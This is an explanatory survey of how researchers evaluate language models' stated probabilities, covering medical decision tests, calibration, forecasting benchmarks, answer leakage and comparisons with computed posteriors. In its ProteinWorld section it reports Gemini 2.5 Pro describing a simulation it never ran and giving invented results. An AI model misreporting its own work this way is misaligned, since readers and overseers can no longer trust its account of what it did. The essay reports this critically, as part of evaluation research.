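These methods can disagree even when a model is working well. A model whose estimate of the chance of illness is 9% might output "9%", answer "no" all hundred times it is asked whether the patient is ill, and recommend treatment. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model weighs evidence correctly should probably use the stated number, which can be compared directly with 9.2%. But that number may be unrelated to the model's decisions.

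### Do stated probabilities explain decisions?

Yamin and colleagues tested this without assuming what the models' preferences were. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for a probability of illness. They then gave the same descriptions in separate conversations and asked for a decision, so that neither answer could influence the other. Finally, they tested whether a reasonably rational agent who held the stated probabilities could have made those decisions.

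Such an agent may choose somewhat randomly or stay close to a default, as long as it tends to favour actions with higher expected utility. The value it places on an action must depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Otherwise the test could never fail, because we could explain any decisions by supposing that the agent liked making them for patients with those descriptions.

The agent has to meet two conditions. One is *sufficiency*, which means that the stated probability must contain all the information about the illness that affects the decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and 30 of them are. It diagnoses illness in 50 patients, 20 of whom are ill, and declares the other 50 healthy, though 10 of them are ill. Its stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated for this group, but the illness rate is 40% among the patients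 it diagnosed and 20% among the rest. Its decisions must therefore have used information about the illness that the 30% didn't contain.

The other condition is *monotonicity*. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model must shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable if the patient is ill. With only two possible diagnoses, it should diagnose illness more often. The condition is harder to check here because the models could also decline to diagnose. The researchers therefore put the stated probabilities into five groups from lowest to highest and searched for any way of valuing the three actions under which the choices would satisfy the condition. Their statistic is the smallest increase between neighbouring groups under the most favourable valuation. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means no valuation satisfies the condition.

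They proved that any agent of this kind meets both conditions, and that if data meet both, some agent with essentially the same structure could have produced the data. Neither condition is enough alone. For example, a model that states random numbers and makes unrelated random decisions would pass the sufficiency test, even though the numbers wouldn't guide its decisions.

The study tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025. Each of the four tasks had 200 cases, with five repetitions, and the language models could diagnose the condition, diagnose its absence, or defer. The descriptions for structural heart disease came from hospital records, with details such as age and abnormalities on an electrocardiogram. Those for diabetes came from a US health survey. The other two tasks, on fever and colic in children, used probability models built by an expert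 in paediatrics.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained one statistical model to predict illness from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the stated probability and the decision. Adding the decision clearly improved the predictions in 8 of the 16 combinations and made them slightly worse in one. The table gives averages across the four tasks.

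| Model | Reduction in squared error from adding the decision | Monotonicity statistic | Typical variation when asked again | Typical change when told of a scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 0.05 | 11 points | 11 points |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 0.06 | 9 points | 7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 0.11 | 9 points | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 0.07 | 10 points | 22 points |

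The averages combine tasks with very different results. For diabetes, the decision improved predictions by between 21% and 39% for Llama, but by less than 1% for the other models. Heart disease was the only task on which the decision clearly improved predictions for every model.

The monotonicity results were better. Choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations, and in six more they were consistent with a weaker condition, which also allows choices to stay the same between groups. Only Llama on the fever task violated the weaker condition. No model clearly met the stricter one for diabetes.

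The last column comes from asking each model for the probability again after telling it that its score would depend on its squared error. An honest forecaster has no reason to change its answer, because squared error is a proper scoring rule. Only Llama's answers changed by much more than they ordinarily vary.

The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities agreed with each other. Suppose a model estimates that 20% of patients have some abnormality, and that the chance of illness is 60% with it and 5% without it. Given no other information about a patient, its estimated chance of illness should be 16%. The models' errors on such questions were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical baseline, and no model was consistently best. A model's decisions can therefore fit its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

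Yamin and colleagues conclude that the stated probabilities of the strongest models they tested are imperfect but useful summaries of what guides their decisions. The failures of sufficiency could mean that models have information they leave out of the stated number. Miscalibration doesn't seem to explain the failures, since recalibrating the numbers didn't remove them. But imprecision may explain some of them. If a model's decisions follow a steady 30% while its stated number varies between 20% and 40%, the decisions will add information even though the model isn't systematically leaving anything out.

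Passing both tests would show only that the model behaved on those cases as some agent who held the stated probability would. It wouldn't prove that the model holds that probability, since a sufficiently capable deceiver could also pass. It also wouldn't show that the probability was warranted. A doctor who says 90% after one positive test, and then makes every decision as if 90% were correct, could pass as easily as one who says 9%.

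### Do norms of rationality apply?

Hofweber and colleagues call a toaster *arational* because norms of rationality don't apply to it, whereas a person who believes contradictory things is irrational. They argue that whether a language model is arational depends on how developers trained it.

They start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, something has gone wrong if you believe you are, but not if you only imagine it. Pre-training shapes a model's internal states to predict text, so a state that represents the world falsely still does its job if it helps with the prediction. Its falsity isn't a defect, so it isn't a belief. This would be true even if the model contained a detailed representation of the world. The requirement to be consistent doesn't apply for a similar reason, since a pre-trained model learns from text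 that is full of contradictions, while people learn from a world that contains none.

Fine-tuning can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states may acquire the function of being true, and then it makes sense to require them to be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for its truth, could have the same effect. They acknowledge the worry that human raters reward what they *think* is true. That doesn't seem to prevent a model from having beliefs, since teachers also reward what they think is true, and their students still form beliefs.

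A system's purpose doesn't determine how it achieves that purpose, so Herrmann and Levinstein reject the simpler argument that models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict text. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and people came to track the truth partly as a result. This doesn't refute Hofweber and colleagues, who could agree that a pre-trained model tracks the truth and still deny that it is supposed to. But for predicting what a model will do, whether it tracks the truth seems to matter more than whether it is supposed to.

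Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a model's internal state belief-like, rather than asking what the state is for. A model can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the state should usually be correct on questions the model ought to get right.
- *Coherence*: it should roughly obey logic and probability, and shouldn't change when someone rephrases a sentence without altering its meaning.
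- *Uniformity*: it should work in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

They would look for such states with a *probe*, a separate program meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a sentence as true. One earlier set of probes was over 80% accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, so the probes were probably detecting something other than truth. To test whether the model uses such a state, researchers can alter it and see whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way.

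They doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in models, but the joint test of probabilities and decisions suggests that it can reveal a good deal, at least in simple tasks. Wilder, a co-author of that study, argues that attributing beliefs to a system is useful if it helps us predict what the system will do. He thinks this requires some standard of rationality, because any behaviour would fit sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. He also asks whether the believer would be the underlying model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model together with a whole conversation. If the same model says 9% when playing a cheerful doctor and 90% when playing an anxious one, we might be looking at a single incoherent believer or at two believers who are each coherent.

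The philosopher Simon Goldstein has argued that language models can never be ideally rational. His argument relies on the difference between how likely words are to continue a text and how likely they are to be true. "It will rain tomorrow" is a more common sentence than "it will rain or snow tomorrow", although the second is at least as likely to be true. If a model's predictions follow the probabilities of words, they won't always obey the laws of probability, and someone could offer the model a set of bets that it was bound to lose overall.

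One reply is that a model can write out a calculation before stating its result, and the most probable next words may then be the correct ones. The point about purposes also applies, since a system trained to predict text might do so partly by working out what is true. These replies don't show that any model is perfectly coherent, and the models in the medical study weren't. But people aren't either, and we still judge their inferences. So Herrmann and Levinstein ask only that a model be coherent enough for it to be useful to speak of its beliefs.

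An evaluator can test a model's stated probabilities without settling questions about belief. If a prompt gives the 1% prior, the error rates and the positive result, and asks for the probability they support, then 90% is the wrong answer whether or not the model believes it. The evaluator can also check whether the model gives the same number when asked again later, and whether that number predicts its diagnoses. The evaluator would need to know more about belief before accusing the model of lying, because a liar has to believe something other than what it says.

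## What outcomes can and cannot show

A model's stated probabilities can predict its own diagnoses and still be wrong about the patients. We can check the probabilities against who turns out to be ill, but we need many patients to learn much this way.

### Calibration and discrimination

If a forecaster is *calibrated*, about 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance do happen. *Discrimination* is how well it separates the events that happen from those that don't. In diagnosis, a common measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient received a higher probability of illness than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. The *Brier score*, which combines calibration and discrimination, is the squared penalty from Horowitz's election example, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

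Suppose three doctors each advise the same 1,000 women, of whom 10 are ill, using the original test.

| What the doctor does | Says after a positive | Says after a negative | Calibrated? | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the base rate to everyone | 1% | 1% | Yes | 50% | 0.0099 |
| Combines the base rate and the test | 9.2% | 0.1% | Yes | 90% | 0.0092 |
| Neglects the base rate | 91% | 10% | No | 90% | 0.083 |

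The doctor who tells everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated, although she never looks at a test result. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a forecaster used the evidence about each case. The doctor who neglects the base rate does use the test results, and he ranks the women as well as the doctor who reasons correctly, but his numbers are far too high. Language models can have a similar fault. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) found that two frontier models ranked biological hypotheses well but had Brier scores no better than those of a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

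Using the evidence can even make calibration look worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest 0.5% each, and one of the five wins. Her calibration is poor, because 20% of the cardinals she put at 10% were elected and none of those she put at 0.5%. But her average Brier score is 0.0085, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.0099.

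Another common measure, the *log score*, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the best possible is zero. It penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. Someone who gives an event no chance gets a Brier score of 1 if it happens, but a log score of minus infinity.

Both are proper scoring rules, so they reward honesty. Accuracy is the proportion of events for which the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%, and it isn't a proper scoring rule. A doctor who told all 1,000 women that they had no chance of being ill would be 99% accurate.

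### Why it takes many outcomes

We can work out what an unwarranted probability costs under the Brier score. Let p be the warranted probability and q the stated one, and suppose that events with this evidence happen a proportion p of the time. The score is (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it doesn't, so the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

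The p(1 − p) term comes from the uncertainty that the evidence leaves, and no choice of q can reduce it. The (q − p)² term is the penalty for stating a probability other than the warranted one. It is zero only when q equals p, which is why the Brier score is proper.

Suppose the evidence supports 70% and a forecaster says 90%.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
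|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The unwarranted forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. It is worse by 0.04 on average only because it scores so badly when the event doesn't happen. After ten independent questions of this kind, the forecaster who says 90% still has a 15% chance of being ahead and a 23% chance of being tied.

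To see how many questions would reveal the error, we need to know how much the difference between the two scores varies. Its standard deviation on a single question is about 0.1833. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from its true value, is this figure divided by the square root of the number of questions. The expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when the number of questions is:

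(1.96 × 0.1833 / 0.04)² ≈ 81

Even a test with 81 questions would miss the error about half the time, because the observed difference is often smaller than expected. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 165 questions. Smaller errors require many more. If the forecaster had said 80%, the expected difference would reach the threshold only after about 323 questions.

The log score shows why a single outcome is weak evidence about which of two forecasts is better. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the weight of evidence that the outcome provides for one probability over the other. If one forecaster says 90% and the other says 70%, the outcome provides about 1.1 decibans in favour of 90% if the event happens, and about 4.8 in favour of 70% if it doesn't. When 70% is right, each outcome provides on average about two-thirds of a deciban in its favour, which is less than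 Good thought people could perceive.

The derivation assumes that events happen as often as the evidence suggests, which isn't always true. With the faulty batch of tests, only 1% of women who test positive are ill. A doctor who had no way of knowing about the fault would be warranted in saying 9.2%, but over enough patients he would score worse than a colleague who forgot the results and said 1%. So a poor record over many cases shows that something is wrong, but the problem may be the evidence rather than the forecaster's reasoning.

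Average scores also depend on how hard the questions are, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an event with an even chance and only 0.0475 for one with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives 50% on all the other questions averages 0.125. A second forecaster, who gives 5% for every rare event but averages 0.15 on the other questions, scores about 0.1 overall and so appears better.

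### Outcome bias

People often judge a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions to 20 students. In one case, a man of 55 had chest pain that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead.

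The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. Afterwards, the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had still given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

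The students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the description mentioned, so in another experiment Baron and Hershey used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he had the same $200 either way.

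One possible explanation is that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking people to rate the importance of various considerations. The outcome affected the ratings for physicians' decisions to operate, but had no clear effect on those for patients' decisions or for decisions about diagnostic tests, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

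*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. Only 44 participants said that the outcome shouldn't count, and even among them, those who read about a success gave higher ratings. Most of the others may have believed that a good decision is one that turns out well, whereas Baron and Hershey's students mostly agreed that the outcome shouldn't count but let it affect their ratings anyway.

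Outcomes are sometimes useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what someone knew, a bad result is some evidence that they ignored a risk. If all we knew about Clifford's shipowner was that his ship had sunk, we could reasonably become more suspicious of him. We can also use outcomes to learn about probabilities in similar cases, just as we can draw cards from an unfamiliar deck to learn how many are red. But once we know what evidence someone had and what it supports, we learn nothing more from the outcome about whether they reasoned well.

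### How well models forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests models on events that haven't happened yet. It compares the models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its market questions come from prediction platforms, and its dataset questions come from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models and retrieves current information. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On an early leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked ahead of the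 superforecasters.

For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, and the newest models haven't answered any of the same questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty to compare them. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November 2026.

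Contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus also suggest that the best systems and the best people are now close in forecasting skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time in September 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a separate summer contest, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals in the summer 2026 contest still beat every individual bot.

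Some of this success may come from copying people's forecasts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting and so has an interest in the comparison, points out in *Not So Fast* that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Repeating a good market's price may well be warranted, as adopting a reliable colleague's estimate may be for a doctor, but it doesn't show that the model can weigh the evidence itself. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the market price openly and measuring how much they improve on it.

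They also warn that a leaderboard can reward gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who says 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who treats a particular party's victory as certain gets 0 or 1, depending on who wins. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad, but he has an even chance of coming first. This is why the 81 questions in the earlier calculation had to be independent. Testing forecasters over several periods makes such gambles less likely to succeed.

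### When the answer leaks

Waiting for events takes months or years, so researchers often use *backtesting*, which means asking a model about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. The model can then get the right answer without inferring it from the evidence it was given.

Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on questions with settled answers can deduce that the answer is no. They estimate that at least 3.8% of one published set of questions, and at least 10% of another, had similar faults. Questions written from news reports after the event can also reveal the answer by being too specific. If a question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit,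 a model can guess that one was, because hardly anyone would otherwise think to ask.

Search engines are another source of leaks. The researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, and limited the results to pages from January through September 2024. They got a page dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, perhaps because the search engine's ranking reflected what became important later.

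A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish cutoff dates for their training data, but these don't guarantee that the model saw nothing later. Researchers asked GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it gave no date. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Testing a model only on events after its release is safer, as long as later instructions or search results don't reveal the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that cleaning the test data can't remove what is already in a model's parameters.

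A larger sample tends to even out luck, but not the advantage a model has on every question whose answer it has memorized. If the evidence supports 70% but the model has memorized that the event happened and gives 99%, its Brier score is 0.0001, which is better than the 0.09 for the warranted forecast.

*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines this problem in models that read central-bank statements. A model given a 2021 statement from the Federal Reserve may predict rising inflation because it remembers that inflation rose. One check is to give the model only the date and ask for the outcome. If it does just as well without the statement, its success is no evidence that it learned anything from reading the statement. But when inflation moves in the same direction in almost every quarter of a year, this check can't distinguish a model that remembers each quarter from one that remembers only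 the general direction that year.

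## Comparing a stated probability with a computed posterior

An evaluator who relies on outcomes needs many of them to detect that a model says 90% when the evidence supports 70%. If she writes the evidence herself, she needs far fewer questions, because she can calculate the probability it supports and compare the model's answer with that. This comparison doesn't require an outcome, so she can use invented cases, such as a fictional patient.

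### The procedure

The probability the evaluator calculates is the *reference posterior*. For the patient with the positive test, the method has five steps.

1. Choose the hypotheses and the prior. The patient has the condition or doesn't, and the prior is 1%.
2. Choose the likelihoods. A positive result has a probability of 90% if she is ill and 9% if she is healthy.
3. Put these figures and the test result in a prompt, preferably with an invented disease.
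4. Ask the model several times for the probability that she is ill.
5. Calculate the reference posterior, which is 9.2%, and measure how far each answer is from it.

It is best to measure each answer's distance from the computed posterior before averaging. If the posterior is 9%, a model that gives 4% half the time and 14% the other half has the correct average, although each answer is off by 5 percentage points.

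The result also depends on how the evaluator obtains the probability in step 4. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that responds to a patient's record with "urgent review" 45% of the time and "immediate escalation" 15% of the time. Rewording the prompt might change these figures to 20% and 40%, but the two phrases mean the same thing, so the total for urgent replies is still 60%. That total is how often the model gives an urgent reply, which may differ from the probability that the case is urgent. Dixon therefore uses cases with known posteriors to learn how to convert the first into the second, which might turn 60% into 51%. In tests with two models, probabilities obtained from phrases did better than the numbers the models wrote when asked.

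So a large gap may come from how a model expresses probabilities, even if it has weighed the evidence well. But the conversion can hide the mistakes an evaluator is looking for. If a model always neglects the base rate in the same way, a conversion learned from its answers could correct for this and make the model appear to reason better than it does.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of the gap is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If the reference posterior gives the hypotheses probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model gives them q₁, q₂ and so on, the divergence is:

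KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

For a doctor or a model that says 90% when the reference is 9.2%, this comes to:

0.092 × ln(0.092/0.90) + 0.908 × ln(0.908/0.10) ≈ −0.21 + 2.00 = 1.79

The divergence is measured in *nats* because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. If the reference were right, its log score would be better than the stated probability's by this amount on average. In Turing's units, 1.79 nats is about 7.8 decibans, so each patient's outcome would on average provide that much evidence for 9.2% over 90%.

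| Stated probability | Mistake that could produce it | KL divergence from 9.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Misremembering the false positive rate as 5% | 0.015 |
| 1% | Overlooking the test result | 0.13 |
| 50% | Counting the result twice | 0.39 |
| 90% | Repeating the detection rate | 1.79 |
| 0% | Ruling the illness out | Infinite |

The last row is infinite because no later evidence could make up for ruling out something that might be true. The order of the two distributions in the formula matters. If the stated probabilities come first, the penalty for saying 0% is only about 0.1 nats, while the penalty for saying 90% is still 1.83. An evaluator who worries about models ruling out hypotheses that might be true should therefore put the reference first.

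Infinite divergences make averages useless, so evaluators often replace a stated zero with a tiny number. If that number is one in a million, the divergence for an answer of 0% is 0.96 nats, which is better than for an answer of 90%. If it is one in a trillion, the divergence is 2.2 nats, which is worse. If a model often outputs zero, its average divergence can therefore depend heavily on the replacement number.

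### Checking that the probabilities are coherent

The comparison makes little sense if the model's answers don't form a probability distribution. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, therefore first looked for *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that each look fair by someone's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens.

They took questions about future events from ForecastBench and tested three requirements, with ten scenarios for each. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. An event can't be more probable than another event that it guarantees. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, violated all three requirements when they asked each question in a separate conversation.

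- It gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88% chance that it wouldn't.
- It gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 during the year, and a 90% chance that it would close below $140.
- It gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, and a 10% chance of a death toll in "four figures".

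Suppose Gemini bought a ticket for each of the first two events, each paying $1 if its event happened. At Gemini's own prices, the two tickets would cost $1.23 together. Exactly one of them would pay, so Gemini would be certain to lose 23 cents.

When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios produced a violation for almost every combination of model and requirement. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model. It also fell markedly for the third model, Qwen 2.5 32B.

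The high rates across conversations overstate the problem. The researchers counted every discrepancy, however small, including a case where Gemini gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the presidency and a non-Democrat 55%. In the medical study by Yamin and colleagues, models' answers to the same question typically varied by about 10 percentage points. Two answers that vary that much will seldom add up to exactly 100%, even if their averages do. One pair of questions was also not quite equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

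The lower rates within a conversation are also easy to explain, because a model with its earlier answer of 35% in context only needs to subtract to get the next one. But the within-conversation test was more relevant to the next part of the study, in which each model gave probabilities for a complete set of proteins in one reply.

### Invented proteins and a guessing game

Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, an environment in which a model has to work out which of eight fictional proteins a sample contains. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of eight attributes in each protein, and a description of six experiments. After each experiment, the model states a probability for every protein. The names and numbers are new in each world, so the model can't have learned the answers in training.

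In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly. In a smaller example, four proteins are equally likely before an experiment measures the sample's "Helix-Torsion Index" as −1.47. The index averages −0.78 in Xylocorein and 0.94 in Nebulase. Given the spread of each distribution, the result is about 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase. The other two proteins are practically impossible, so the reference posterior is 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase.

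When Gemma 4 31B answered immediately, it gave probabilities of 64.3% and 35.7%. It chose the right protein, but its probabilities implied a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 29, and its KL divergence was about 0.32 nats. When it could reason first, it calculated each likelihood, applied Bayes' rule and got 96.7% and 3.3%.

The other environment was Twenty Questions, where the model tries to identify an animal. Nobody can specify the true probability of "yes" for every animal and every possible question, so the researchers took these likelihoods from the model. Suppose a sea otter and a capybara are left on its list, and the answers so far are that the animal swims well and is active by day. Asked about each animal separately, the model estimates the probabilities of these two answers as 99% and 80% for the otter, and 90% and 50% for the capybara. Multiplying them gives 0.79 and 0.45, which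 makes the otter 64% likely. If the model instead gives each animal 50% because it judges that both fit the answers equally well, its judgment is inconsistent with its own likelihoods. This test doesn't measure whether those likelihoods were sensible. The list of animals also changes after each question, because the model adds new candidates and the program removes poor ones.

In each environment, the researchers compared the model with two Bayesian programs. The first updated on the evidence the model had collected, so this comparison showed how well the model drew conclusions from that evidence. The second chose its own experiments or questions, so this comparison showed how much the model's mistakes hindered its search for the answer.

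Five models did badly in both environments when they had to answer without reasoning. Their divergence from the reference became large after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, the program that chose its own experiments gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points higher, on average, than any of the models did. The stronger models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, as Gemma did with Xylocorein. The weaker models did little better than chance.

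### Reasoning and code

Three of the five models could also reason before answering, and all three did much better when they did. Their divergence in the simple version of ProteinWorld fell almost to zero, regardless of how many experiments they had seen. Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian program at finding the right protein, and in Twenty Questions, Gemma's answers remained mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

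The remaining mistakes in the simple protein tasks that Filbry and colleagues examined were arithmetic errors, or cases where the model ran out of room before finishing. The models set up the problem correctly. They also often kept checking a correct answer needlessly for thousands of tokens.

The hard version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods. The attributes depend on each other and the experiments are noisy, so even the evaluator has to estimate the reference posterior by simulating thousands of samples. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on this version with and without code execution. The table shows its answers in one example with four equally likely proteins and two experimental results. The divergences are calculated from the probabilities the study reports.

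| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini determined that it needed a simulation, then described running one and gave made-up results, although it had no way to run it. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations that ruled out two proteins whose combined probability was 42%. With code, it wrote and ran a correct simulation. Across the full set of hard tasks, code reduced both its divergence and its disadvantage against the Bayesian program to nearly zero.

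The invented simulation shows the risk of judging a model's inference by its written explanation. Gemini's explanation included the right method and a false claim to have used it, so a reader without the reference posterior could easily have believed the 85%. Gemma 4 31B didn't invent a simulation, since it correctly identified that it couldn't run code.

These results make it hard to say in general whether language models can update on evidence correctly. Gemma's answer to the Xylocorein problem was wrong or exactly right depending on whether it could reason first. An evaluator should therefore test a model with the same reasoning settings and tools that people will use. Filbry and colleagues also question software that has a model estimate only small pieces of a problem and then calculates the posterior for it. In Twenty Questions, three recent reasoning models did about as well when they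 played the whole game without such software.

### Locating the mistake

The gap alone doesn't show which part of the inference went wrong. To find out, we can ask the model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior separately, and then calculate the posterior that follows from its stated prior and likelihoods.

Suppose a model reads that the prior is 1%, but gives 5% when we ask how likely the illness was before the test. It correctly takes the likelihood ratio to be 10. Its own numbers commit it to odds of 10:19, or about 34%, but it says 60%. The distance between 60% and the warranted 9.2% therefore has two parts. In decibans:

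total error = 7.2 from the wrong prior + 4.5 from combining the numbers wrongly = 11.7

A mistaken likelihood ratio would add a third part. If the prompt hadn't stated the prior, we might have to accept 5% as a reasonable prior, but the model would still be wrong to say 60%, since that answer doesn't follow from the numbers it gave. *BASIL* (2025) uses a similar comparison to study models that defer too much to their users. It treats a model's "beliefs" as only the probabilities the model states, so it doesn't have to settle what goes on inside the model.

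*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of inconsistency as an "information processing gap". According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen's team asked models for priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses, multiplied the priors by the likelihoods, and measured the KL divergence between the result and the posterior the model gave.

The idea comes from Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 described Bayes' rule as a way of processing information, with the prior and the likelihoods as input and the posterior and the overall probability of the data as output. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) explains that Zellner measured the loss by the difference between the information in the output and in the input, and that only the Bayesian posterior minimises it. This loss is the KL divergence with the stated probabilities as the first argument. It is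 about 0.13 nats for the model that gives 60% when the posterior computed from its own numbers is 34%. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that this loss measures departure from the prior and the likelihoods, which need not move the stated probability further from the truth.

That distinction helps explain a surprising result from Chen and colleagues. Some ways of getting models to use evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on rules of thumb the models had learned. The rules of thumb often did better than exact Bayesian calculation on the models' intended tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the probabilities the models started from were wrong.

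Suppose a model accepts the 1% prior but thinks the test gives false positives in only 0.9% of healthy people. By its numbers, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 100, which implies a 50% chance of illness. If the model says 15% instead, its answer is inconsistent with those numbers but much closer to the warranted 9.2%. Making it follow Bayes' rule without correcting the false positive rate would make its answer worse. Whether a model's answer is consistent with its own numbers therefore doesn't establish how close that answer is to the warranted one.

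### Comparisons with people

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked for priors, likelihoods and posteriors separately and compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with people from an earlier experiment. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model first estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. It is then told that one of them, say the man, has performed surgery, and estimates the chance again. It also estimates what percentage of male doctors and male nurses perform surgery. Each model answered 420 times, and the earlier experiment had 294 participants.

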